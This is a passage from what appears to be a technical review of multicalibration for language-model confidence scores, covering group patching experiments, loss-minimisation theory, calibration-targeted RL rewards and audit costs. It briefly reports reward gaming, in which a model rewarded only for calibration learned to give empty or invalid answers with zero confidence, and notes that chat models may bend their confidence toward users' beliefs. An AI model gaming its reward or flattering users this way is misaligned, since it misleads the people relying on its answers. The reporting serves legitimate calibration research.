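In Fedorova and colleagues' computer-security example, answers with confidence scores between 70% and 80% were right 50.0% of the time if the reasoning had weighed several options and 90.6% of the time otherwise. Both groups were small, with 53 answers in the more accurate one and about 34 in the other, judging from the percentages. The gap is too wide to be an ordinary sampling error, but with 39 topics and ten questions about the reasoning, there were many chances to find a striking case.

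Their main experiment provides stronger evidence. Qwen3-8B answered questions from four benchmarks, and the researchers corrected its P(True) scores by patching with different sets of groups. The table shows Brier scores on 2,938 to 4,126 new answers per benchmark.

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| None (histogram binning) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
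| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. On every benchmark except PopQA, reasoning groups alone did better than topics alone, and adding topics to them barely helped. PopQA is different, perhaps because Qwen3-8B answered only 21% of its questions correctly and its accuracy varied sharply by topic. After histogram binning, the worst PopQA topic had a calibration error of 0.436, or a typical gap of 66 points between confidence and accuracy. Using topics as groups reduced the error to 0.090.

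Some of the gain depends on the larger model that labelled the reasoning. When Qwen3-8B labelled its own reasoning instead, the Brier score with both kinds of group was 0.121 on MMLU and 0.149 on MMLU-Pro, a smaller improvement over topics alone. Another method, which needed much less compute and no second model, formed groups from the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words such as "perhaps" and "however". It achieved more than half of the gain on every benchmark except PopQA.

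Calibration within topics did not improve along with the Brier scores. The average topic error rose slightly on two benchmarks, fell slightly on one and stayed the same on the other. The worst-topic errors also rose on some benchmarks and fell on others, but they are hard to interpret because small topics have few answers at each score level. A topic with 1% of the MMLU test answers has about 41 answers, divided among as many as ten score levels. If all ten were in use, even perfectly calibrated scores would have an expected error of about 0.04 by chance, more than the 0.030 measured for the worst topic.

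Fedorova and colleagues also tried the method on a safety task, in which Qwen3-8B judged whether a response to a request was unsafe. The same ten questions hardly helped, lowering the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five questions written for the task, such as whether the reasoning described a concrete way for the response to cause harm, lowered it to 0.102. The best groups therefore depend on what the score is meant to predict.

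### When an extra group can help

It seems natural that more groups should make a score more accurate, but Fedorova and colleagues show that this is not always true. They start with a list of required groups, such as medical questions, and ask when adding others can lower the final Brier score. Their answer applies to any procedure that always makes the most valuable patch available and lowers the Brier score at every step. An extra group can help only if at least one of two conditions holds:

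- At some step, a patch from the extra group is more valuable than the best patch from the required groups.
- After the procedure has finished with the required groups, the score is still miscalibrated on the extra group.

To prove this, suppose neither condition holds. The procedure then makes the same patches with the extra group as without it and stops at the same point, so the final scores are identical. Reasoning groups can meet the second condition when they separate answers whose errors cancel within a topic, as in computer security.

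Meeting a condition doesn't guarantee an improvement, because a valuable patch can prevent later ones. In one example from Fedorova and colleagues, three kinds of answer, A, B and C, are equally common. The required group contains A and B, the extra group contains all three, and the tolerance is 0.2.

| Kind of answer | Accuracy | Starting score | Required group only | With the extra group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
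| A | 100% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0% | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.56 | 0.133 | 0.32 |

With only the required group, the procedure corrects A and B separately. Each patch lowers the Brier score by (1/3) × 0.8² = 0.213. The extra group lets it patch A and C together, since both have a score of 0.2. Their combined accuracy is 80%, so this patch lowers the Brier score by (2/3) × 0.6² = 0.24, and the procedure chooses it first. All three kinds now have a score of 0.8, the remaining errors are within the tolerance, and the procedure stops.

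A stricter tolerance would not solve the problem. Once A and B have the same score, patching on either group cannot separate them, because each group contains both. Patching until no error remained would give A and B a score of 0.5 and C a score of 0.6, with a Brier score of 0.247. That is still much worse than 0.133, even though the patched scores would be perfectly calibrated on one more group.

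The example uses only three kinds of answer and a badly wrong starting score, so such failures may be rare in practice. On all four benchmarks, the procedure selected a reasoning patch over a topic patch at some step, and the final Brier score improved. But because failures are possible, a developer should compare Brier scores on new answers before keeping an extra group.

### Testing on groups the correction did not use

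A correction that works on its own groups may not help on others, and these studies mostly test the groups they corrected. Fedorova and colleagues, however, also tested their reasoning-only correction on topics it had not used. It lowered the average topic error on all four benchmarks compared with histogram binning. On MMLU-Pro, the error was 0.027 with histogram binning, 0.018 with reasoning groups and 0.015 with topic groups, so the reasoning groups achieved about three quarters of the reduction that the topic groups did. On PopQA, the errors were 0.041, 0.032 and 0.009, so the reasoning groups achieved only about a quarter. Someone who needs a guarantee for a particular topic should therefore include that topic among the groups used for correction.

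*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why unlisted groups can benefit. The paper covers models used as judges, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. These judges can favour the first answer, longer answers, or answers by models from their own family. The paper's method corrects the judge's confidence using embeddings of the text, without needing a list of these biases.

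The paper proves a limit on the remaining error in any group. Part of that limit is how much of the judge's error the embedding fails to capture, multiplied by how much of the group's membership it fails to capture. This part is small if either factor is small, so a group can benefit even when the embedding does not reveal who belongs to it. But if the embedding captures neither, the correction may do nothing. Suppose people always prefer the first answer in half of the cases and the second answer in the other half, and the embedding cannot distinguish the halves. A constant score of 0.5 then passes every test based on the embedding, yet it is wrong by 50 points in each half. Adding the group explicitly removes this part of the limit.

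On five human preference datasets, the method reduced the error on both listed and unlisted groups and predicted the preferences better. These results are encouraging, but the method predicted what people preferred, which may differ from what is correct.

### How far the results reach

The four main studies all used open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. The researchers chose the groups, or the method that produced them, and mostly tested the confidence scores on the same kinds of group. They drew the questions for correction and testing from the same collections. The biographies are about people from real searches, but they all respond to a single standard request.

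Fedorova and colleagues also tested corrections on new questions. They fitted a correction to Qwen3-8B's confidence scores on one benchmark and applied it to another, for all 12 possible pairs. Using reasoning groups as well as topics gave a better Brier score than topics alone for every pair, perhaps because "the reasoning expresses uncertainty" means much the same in any subject. For 11 of the 12 pairs, the Brier score was also better than that of the uncorrected confidence scores.

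The exception was a correction fitted on PopQA and applied to MMLU. It worsened the raw confidence score's Brier score from 0.233 to 0.269 when it used topics and reasoning, and to 0.432 when it used topics alone. Qwen3-8B was right on 21% of the PopQA questions and 83% of the MMLU questions, so a correction that suited PopQA made the confidence scores far too low on MMLU.

No published work appears to test multicalibration on a frontier model's confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures the overall calibration of more capable models, though newer ones have since replaced them. Claude Opus 4.6 had 76.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.069, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 82.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.086. Both had a Brier score of 0.103. If each model had always reported its own accuracy as its confidence, the Brier scores would have been about 0.182 for Claude and 0.143 for Gemini. Both models'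 confidence was therefore informative, and Claude's improved more on this baseline.

Errors this small leave ordinary calibration less to correct than in the older models. We can't tell from them how much correcting by group would add, since errors in different groups can cancel out in the overall error. Outside researchers could test this using stated confidence and groups based on topic, since both require only the model's text. Groups based on reasoning would be harder to test when the vendor doesn't show the model's full reasoning.

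## Whether training alone makes a language model multicalibrated

The corrections described so far adjust the confidence scores of a finished model. They might be unnecessary if training, which aims to reduce prediction errors, had already removed the errors within groups. A theorem about large neural networks and experiments on base models, which have learned only to predict text, support this idea. But both concern the probabilities that training optimises directly, and most confidence reports use other numbers.

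### Why minimising loss should remove bias

Loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise, averaged over the data. Squared loss is the same as the Brier score. Let *c* be a test that looks at a question-answer pair *x* and its score *f*(*x*) and returns a number between −1 and 1. The score's bias on this test is

β = E[*c*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) · (*y* − *f*(*x*))],

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Now add β*c* to the score and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, start from the fact that this lowers the squared loss by at least β². The calculation is much like the one that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used to prove that patching stops, and the cut-off can only move a score closer to the outcome.

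In the earlier example, state capitals and academic citations both have a score of 0.8. If *c* is 1 for capitals and −1 for citations, the bias β is 0.15. The correction raises the score for capitals to 0.95 and lowers the score for citations to 0.65, which reduces the loss by β², or 0.0225.

A neural network can compute this correction. Suppose that *f* is a network with *n* nodes, its basic computing units, and that a network with *k* nodes can compute the test. A network with *n* + *k* + 2 nodes can then compute the corrected score, using the two extra nodes for the cut-off. Correcting a bias lowers the loss, so if no network of this slightly larger size has a much lower loss than *f*, then *f* has little bias on any test that a network with *k* nodes can compute.

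### The theorem and its exceptions

Let OPT(*n*) be the lowest loss that any network with *n* nodes can reach, and suppose that the loss of *f* is within ε of it. The corrected network cannot have a loss below OPT(*n* + *k* + 2), so

β² ≤ OPT(*n*) − OPT(*n* + *k* + 2) + ε.

If the extra nodes would lower the best loss by at most α, the bias is at most √(α + ε). The argument fails for at most (*k* + 2)/α sizes, those at which the extra nodes would lower the loss by more than α. The best loss is never above 1 and never rises as networks grow, so in a sequence of sizes spaced *k* + 2 apart, it can drop by more than α at most 1/α times, and there are *k* + 2 such sequences.

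Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for all other sizes, any network within ε of the lowest loss for its size is multicalibrated, with tolerance √(α + ε), for every test that *k* nodes can compute. The network can be too small to represent the true probabilities. They extend the result to other losses, including the log loss that language models minimise in training.

With *k* = 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.01, α is 0.0001 and there may be about 10 million exceptional sizes. They make up only 1% of the sizes up to a billion nodes, but they could include every size below 10 million. The tolerance applies to a group's average gap multiplied by its share of the data. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of 10 percentage points in a group with a tenth of the data, and any gap in a group with a hundredth of the data.

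Adding a small penalty for size to the loss and letting training choose the size avoids the exceptions, which may be hard to rule out without the penalty. Błasiok and colleagues prove that for a simpler class of predictors, which use only a few of the available inputs, the number of exceptions can be proportional to *k*/α, even for multiaccuracy.

The larger gap is that the theorem assumes a network close to the best possible one for its size, but does not show that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds such a network or how much data that would take. Language models usually see each training text only once, which makes it more plausible that they reduce the true loss, not just the loss on memorised examples. Still, Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training produces fairness without further effort. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature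 Boosting for Multicalibration*, add that the theorem is not constructive, so it gives no way to work out which tests a particular network should pass.

### From networks to text

A base model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to the correctness of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore use a sampling-based confidence, which estimates the total probability of all the ways of writing the model's most common answer. For example, it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer.

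Suppose that when this confidence is 70%, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its log loss on these questions by multiplying the probability of every phrasing of that answer by 0.643 and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, which would reduce the confidence from 0.7 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment, with a multiplier that depends only on the confidence, can lower its log loss. They call this property local loss optimality. It is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss, because it rules out only one family of improvements.

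To make these improvements, a language model has to begin shifting probability away from "Paris" before it has written anything, because it writes one token at a time. It therefore needs to estimate in advance how likely it is to end up with each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model can compute, at each point in the text, the probability of reaching its most common answer, a small additional circuit can make the adjustment. They assume but do not prove that pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. Their main theoretical support for this assumption is Błasiok and colleagues' theorem.

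The argument leads to the testable prediction that a base model will be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it cannot tell which answer is correct. Researchers can therefore check whether a model meets this condition without labelled answers.

### What 650 evaluations found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They sampled 50 responses to each question. They asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, on the mathematics problems, a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

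Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. Nobody had trained these models to report confidence, so this is strong evidence that calibration can arise from pretraining alone.

Base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they used chain-of-thought reasoning, as expected, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Surprisingly, the models became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. For example, an answer given in 60% of the samples might be right nearly every time.

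To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to immediately predict the distribution of the model's final answers on GSM8K. Across the five models and three response styles, the predictions were least accurate for chain-of-thought responses and for the smallest model answering in sentences. These cases also tended to have the largest calibration errors.

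Many models with further training were overconfident, but calibration depended on the kind of training. Among three related versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and one trained on example responses were better calibrated than one that had also received direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the responses people prefer. Training on example responses still minimises log loss, whereas preference optimisation does not reward accurate probabilities.

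These findings concern only confidence measured by sampling, so they do not show that a base model's stated confidence or P(True) would be calibrated.

### Several data sets are already several groups

The same base model was often calibrated on all four question sets. Low average loss over all its training text would not imply this, because overconfidence on trivia could cancel underconfidence on mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore have to assume local loss optimality on each data set separately. They point out that calibration on several data sets at once is a form of multicalibration, with the data sets as groups.

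In this version of the argument, the allowed adjustments can also depend on which data set a question comes from. The model must then be able to predict its own answers and recognise the data set. The data sets are easy to recognise here, since trivia questions look very different from mathematics problems. The experiments are therefore evidence of calibration within four broad, obvious groups, but not within a large class of subtle ones.

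Pretraining seems to miss finer groups, since the hidden regions of miscalibration that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found were in base models. A small network could locate these regions from the model's internal activations, so their complexity alone may not explain why training left the errors in place. Another possible reason is that the regions are rare in the training text. Correcting a 20-point error in a group that makes up a millionth of the data would lower the average squared loss by only 0.00000004.

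Some questions may also differ too much from the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their prediction to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The training text may repeat a popular false answer more often than the true one, and a model that reproduced those frequencies would be confidently wrong.

### Why calibrated base models still make mistakes

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler argument for calibration after pretraining. Take all the responses to which the model assigns a probability above some threshold. Let δ be the difference between how often the model produces these responses and how often they occur in the training distribution. If δ is not zero, the model could lower its log loss by multiplying the probabilities of these responses by a suitable constant and then rescaling all probabilities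 to sum to 1. The size of δ equals the steepness of the loss, as a function of that constant, where the constant is 1. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end training with a small δ.

This property is much weaker than calibration at every score because it concerns a single threshold. It also describes how well the model imitates its training text, rather than how well a separate score predicts whether an answer is correct.

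Kalai and colleagues use it to show that good calibration in this sense forces a base model to make errors. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, one should expect a base model to give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the distribution of its training text. A confidence report can still be good despite these errors, as long as the false birthdays receive low scores.

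Later training can remove both the errors and the calibration. OpenAI's published results on multiple-choice questions show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of confident errors to how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

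*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes two further effects of training models for conversation. Such models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by a user, and they may adjust their confidence to agree with the user's beliefs, although neither the answer's source nor the user's beliefs affect whether it is correct. In Terranova and colleagues' tests, however, instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence.

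### Rewarding calibrated stated confidence

If training calibrates only what it optimises, the obvious remedy is to optimise the stated confidence too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with reinforcement learning. Their model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence *q*. Its reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

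where *y* is again the outcome. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being correct. The expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, and it then equals *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

The correctness term is essential because, when the researchers rewarded only calibration, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but useless. The squared penalty matters too. With a logarithmic penalty, the best expected reward for an answer with a 50% chance of being right is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In a simple prediction game, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give invalid answers almost every time. On ordinary questions it did not, and its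 results were only slightly worse than with the squared penalty.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B either on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, or on mathematics problems. The table shows the ECE on the kind of question used in training and the average ECE over five or six other question sets. The separate classifier is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

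| Trained on | Method | ECE, same kind of question | ECE, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Base model | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Reward for correctness only | 0.26 | 0.49 |
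| Mathematics | Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the kinds of question used in training. It also improved calibration much more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty, which left the ECE on HotpotQA at 0.34. Rewarding "I don't know" with half a point did little better, with an ECE of 0.31, probably because it trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below one half.

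The low ECE on HotpotQA makes the scores look more informative than they are. The model answered 62.1% of those questions correctly, so always reporting 62.1% confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained model did modestly better, at 0.21. On mathematics, the separate classifier had a better Brier score than the trained model, 0.15 against 0.17.

Calibration was far worse on new kinds of question, where the average ECE was above 0.2. That is a large error, though less than half of what the correctness reward alone produced. Results also varied between the other question sets. On CommonsenseQA, the model rewarded only for correctness looked well calibrated only because it reported 85% to 100% confidence on everything and happened to be right about 90% of the time there. It was badly overconfident elsewhere.

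Results with newer models were mixed. With Qwen3-8B, the calibration reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23, though the average ECE on other question sets fell from 0.29 to 0.17. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model when agreement among its sampled answers matches their correctness, without using stated confidence numbers.

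In principle, a model trained with a squared penalty would raise its average reward by correcting its confidence within every group it can recognise. But this incentive applies only to the training questions, and an ECE for a whole question set doesn't measure calibration within each group, so developers would still have to measure that separately.

### When ordinary training was enough

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* tested in 2024 whether ordinary training is enough to make a model multicalibrated. The researchers defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups in each of nine data sets. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular data, such as income records, and more than 1,700 times on images and text. They measured the calibration error in the worst group, and the table gives four examples of this error.

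| Model and data | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

On tabular data, small neural networks were usually close to multicalibrated already, as expected from the loss argument. Patching helped poorly calibrated methods such as naive Bayes, which treats all features as independent, but isotonic regression, which ignores groups, often helped nearly as much. The exception was a set of mortgage records, where multicalibration reduced the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for models that are normally well calibrated.

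Patching was more useful on images and text, where it improved on ordinary training in five of six cases. But isotonic regression did better than patching for DistilBERT, a small language model the researchers had trained to recognise toxic comments.

Patching also takes data away from training. On the medical survey, the patched results are identical for all six kinds of model, probably because the best setting used every labelled example for patching and none for training. The small neural network's accuracy was 86.4% with ordinary training and 83.5% with patching. Trying the settings took one to two hours for a calibration set of 100,000 examples, and many of them brought no improvement.

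These results do not conflict with the large gains from group corrections on biographies and code. The largest model in the 2024 study had 90 million parameters, and each model had been trained to predict the outcome that the researchers then tested. Stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among samples usually come from models not trained to predict whether their answers are correct, so there is less reason to expect those scores to be calibrated within groups.

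Globus-Harris and Livni Navon address the study's question of whether a separate correction is worth the data it uses. They analyse boosting methods that work like MCGrad but minimise squared loss. They prove that low loss implies multiaccuracy if the predictors can add any multiple of a test to the score. If the predictors can also confine that change to a chosen range of scores, low loss implies multicalibration after a single rounding at the end. Explicit conditions like these are missing for neural networks. However, this approach does not necessarily reduce the number of labelled examples required, because more flexible predictors need more data to train.

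## What an audit needs in labelled answers, computation and reliable labels

An auditor can test a score on a list of groups, which mostly takes labelled answers. The auditor can also search a very large class for any group on which the score fails, but this can take more computation than anyone has. A developer also has to learn a score that will pass, which takes both labelled answers and computation. In every case someone has to decide which answers are correct, and mistakes in these labels can make a badly miscalibrated score look well calibrated.

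### Testing a fixed score on a list of groups

Suppose an auditor has 77 groups, the number in Liu and Wu's study of biographies, and sorts the scores into ten bins, which gives 770 cells. The auditor labels a random sample of answers from each cell and wants every measured accuracy to be within 0.05 of the true one.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the accuracy measured on *n* independent answers misses the true accuracy by more than *t* with probability at most 2exp(−2*nt*²). For a single cell, a margin of 0.05 and a 5% risk of missing it require 738 labels. With 770 cells there are 770 chances of a misleading sample. The union bound handles this: the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so the auditor allows each cell only a 770th of the 5% risk. The number of labels per cell is then

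*n* = ln(2 × 770 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,067.

| Cells checked | Margin | Labels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 770 | 0.05 | 2,067 |
| 10 million | 0.05 | 3,961 |
| 770 | 0.01 | 51,676 |

Adding groups requires few extra labels because the number of groups appears inside a logarithm, but making the margin five times smaller for greater precision takes 25 times as many labels.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. If 90% of the answers in a cell are correct, the usual normal approximation requires about 138 labels instead of 738. Both calculations assume that the answers are independent, but claims from the same biography tend to be right or wrong together. As a result, 2,067 claims about a hundred people provide less information than 2,067 claims that are each about a different person.

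Rare cells are the main difficulty. If a cell holds 0.1% of a model's traffic, an auditor who labels answers at random needs to label about two million to get 2,067 from that cell. The auditor can avoid most of this labelling because a program can compute the score and group membership before anyone checks the answer. The auditor can then pick the cell's members out of a log and label only those, though the log must still contain about two million answers. The auditor must also reweight the labels before using them for a larger group, because a sample that overrepresents medical citations does not represent citations in general.

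The auditor can instead measure a total for each group by multiplying the absolute gap in each cell by the cell's share of all answers and adding up the results. By the same inequality, about 11,400 random answers are enough to estimate this total within 0.05 for all 77 groups at once. However, a cell with 0.1% of the traffic can add at most 0.001 to the total, so the audit could miss scores there that are completely wrong. Most of the theoretical results below limit a total of this kind to a tolerance ε, so they can also allow large errors in small cells.

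### Metrics that avoid bins

The choice of ten bins was arbitrary, and a different choice could change the verdict. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a metric without bins, based on a classical statistic due to Kuiper. For each group, it sorts the *n* answers by score and keeps a running total of the errors,

*C*ⱼ = (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ), summed over the *j* answers with the lowest scores,

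where *s*ᵢ is the score and *y*ᵢ the outcome. The group's error *D* is the highest value of the running total minus the lowest, counting its starting value of zero. This equals the largest total error, in either direction, over any interval of scores, so the data pick the interval.

Before comparing groups, the metric divides each *D* by the noise one would expect from a perfectly calibrated score,

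σ = √(Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ)) / *n*.

It then takes the largest ratio over all groups and multiplies it by the σ of the whole data set, which puts the result back on a scale comparable to an ordinary calibration error. Without the division, the maximum would usually come from a tiny group. A correct score of 0.8 has a noise level of 0.126 in a group of ten answers and 0.004 in a group of 10,000, so among thousands of small groups a few will appear badly miscalibrated by chance. Guy and colleagues confirm experimentally that the metric becomes noisy when they leave out the division.

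In the history and chemistry example, the history scores were off by 10 points in opposite directions. With 100 answers at each score, *D* is about 0.05 and σ is 0.032, so *D*/σ is 1.6. A perfectly calibrated score has roughly the same ratio on average, so this metric would not flag the problem. With 10,000 answers at each score, the ratio would be about 16, which is too large to be due to chance.

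Users can supply their own groups or generate them from features of the data. The generator picks a feature at random, splits the data at that feature's median, keeps one half, and repeats until the remaining group is small, recording every group it creates. These groups are easy to describe, but a failure unrelated to the supplied features may not show up in any of them.

### Distance to a multicalibrated score

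Calibration error can also be measured by how much the scores would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. For ordinary calibration, this measure has at least one advantage over ECE, which can be large even when the scores are close to perfectly calibrated. In the two-point example at the start, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 had an ECE of 0.49, but moving each by 0.01, to 0.50, makes them perfectly calibrated.

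*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) proves, however, that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, even when the true probability of every case is known. A fast exact method would therefore also solve a large family of problems that are widely believed to have no fast solution. Approximations exist, but an audit also needs enough labelled answers. About 1/ε³ are enough to avoid overestimating the distance by more than ε. To avoid underestimating it as well, the number of labels must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct cases, and a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of distinct answers.

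With several groups, each of the two obvious definitions of distance to multicalibration has a serious flaw, as Derhake, Devic and colleagues show in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*. The first is the worst group's distance to calibration, weighted by the group's size. This can be small even when no small change would fix every group at once, because overlapping groups may need conflicting changes. The second is the distance to the nearest score that is perfectly calibrated on all the groups together. They prove that in some cases no finite number of labels can estimate this distance.

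To see why, suppose the only groups are citations and medical answers, and the three kinds of answer below are equally common.

| Kind of answer | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Citation only | 90% | 0.5 |
| Medical citation | 10% | 0.5 |
| Medical only | 90% | 0.5 |

Half of the answers in each group are correct, so the constant score is perfectly multicalibrated and its distance is zero. If the accuracy of the last kind is instead 90.01%, the two groups have different accuracies, and no constant score is calibrated on both. The only perfectly multicalibrated score is then the one that gives each kind its true accuracy, which is 0.4 away from the constant score on average. To measure the distance, an auditor would have to know whether the two groups' accuracies are exactly equal, which sampling can never establish.

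An audit with a tolerance avoids this problem because the constant score would pass in both cases. Derhake and colleagues fix the distance by smoothing it over small changes in the true accuracies, and show that the result is equivalent to also requiring calibration on the intersections of groups. In this example, the medical citations would become their own group, and the constant score would be far from perfect whether or not the accuracies matched. The drawback is that a list of groups can have a very large number of intersections, many of them small.

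### Searching a rich class for a bad group

None of this helps an auditor who does not have a list of groups. That auditor has to search a whole class, for example every group that a small decision tree can pick out, to find a group on which the score fails.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that this search is closely related to the standard problem of weak agnostic learning. A learning algorithm is given cases with yes-or-no labels and a guarantee that some rule in a given class matches the labels noticeably more often than chance. It must find a rule that also beats chance, perhaps by a smaller margin. The problem is called "weak" because a slight advantage is enough, and "agnostic" because it assumes nothing about where the labels came from.

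An auditor can use a learner of this kind to find groups whose scores are too high or too low. For example, the auditor can label each answer that scored 0.8 with its residual, the outcome minus the score. If the score is too high for citations, being a citation correlates with a negative residual, and the learner will find a rule that also correlates with the residuals. The rule may lie outside the original class, but using it to adjust the score still reduces the error.

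Conversely, any learning problem with equally many yes and no labels can be turned into an audit by calling the labels "correct" and "wrong" and giving every case a score of 0.5. If a hidden rule matches 55% of the labels of each kind, the cases it marks as correct are correct 55% of the time, so the score for this group is five percentage points too low. Anyone who could reliably find such groups could solve the learning problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated score is equivalent to weak agnostic learning in this sense, up to a polynomial change in running time and error. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove a similar equivalence for auditing predictions that spread their probability over many possible labels.

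The equivalence implies that auditing is hard for many natural classes of groups, because agnostic learning is hard for them. Suppose each answer has 100 yes-or-no features, and each group consists of the answers that have an odd number of the features on some chosen list. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such groups. By the earlier formula, about 15,000 labels per cell would be enough to measure the accuracy of all of them within 0.05, but trying the groups one by one would take about 10³⁰ steps. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under cryptographic assumptions, the running time in the general case must grow as some fixed power of the number of groups.

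In practice, auditors would use whatever learning program works well on their data. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, assumes that this program always finds the best rule in the class for any weighted set of labels. Even with such a program, and even if it runs very fast, measuring the error of a given score can be NP-hard, although learning a multicalibrated score is not. This is because a group's scores can be too high at some levels and too low at others, as they were for history. To measure the group's total error, the auditor has to guess the direction of the error at every level and find a group that fits the whole pattern. Ten levels have 1,024 possible patterns, which is manageable, but a hundred levels have 2¹⁰⁰, which is too many to check.

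An auditor can make the task easier in two ways. The first is to accept a rough estimate. For *m* score levels, fewer than 4*m* runs of the program give the error within a factor of √*m*, so with 100 levels, 400 runs would be enough to estimate it within a factor of ten. The second is to test for a stricter property called swap multicalibration, which allows a different worst group at each score level. The auditor can then check each level separately, using two runs per level. A small swap error guarantees a small ordinary error, so a score that passes needs no further search. A large swap error is inconclusive, because it can be *m* times the ordinary error. The stricter test also requires more labels.

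Proving that a score fails is therefore much easier than proving that it passes. However a search finds a candidate group, the auditor can check whether the score fails on it by labelling a few hundred fresh answers from that group. A search that finds no failing group is evidence that the score passes only to the extent that it would have found one if one existed. It also provides no evidence about groups outside the class searched.

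### Learning a score that passes

In 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* first established how many labels multicalibration requires for the total error described earlier. As the permitted error ε shrinks, the number of labels must grow as 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration needs only 1/ε², because a developer can estimate the model's overall accuracy and report it as the confidence for every answer. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as many labels for multicalibration, compared with four times as many for ordinary calibration.

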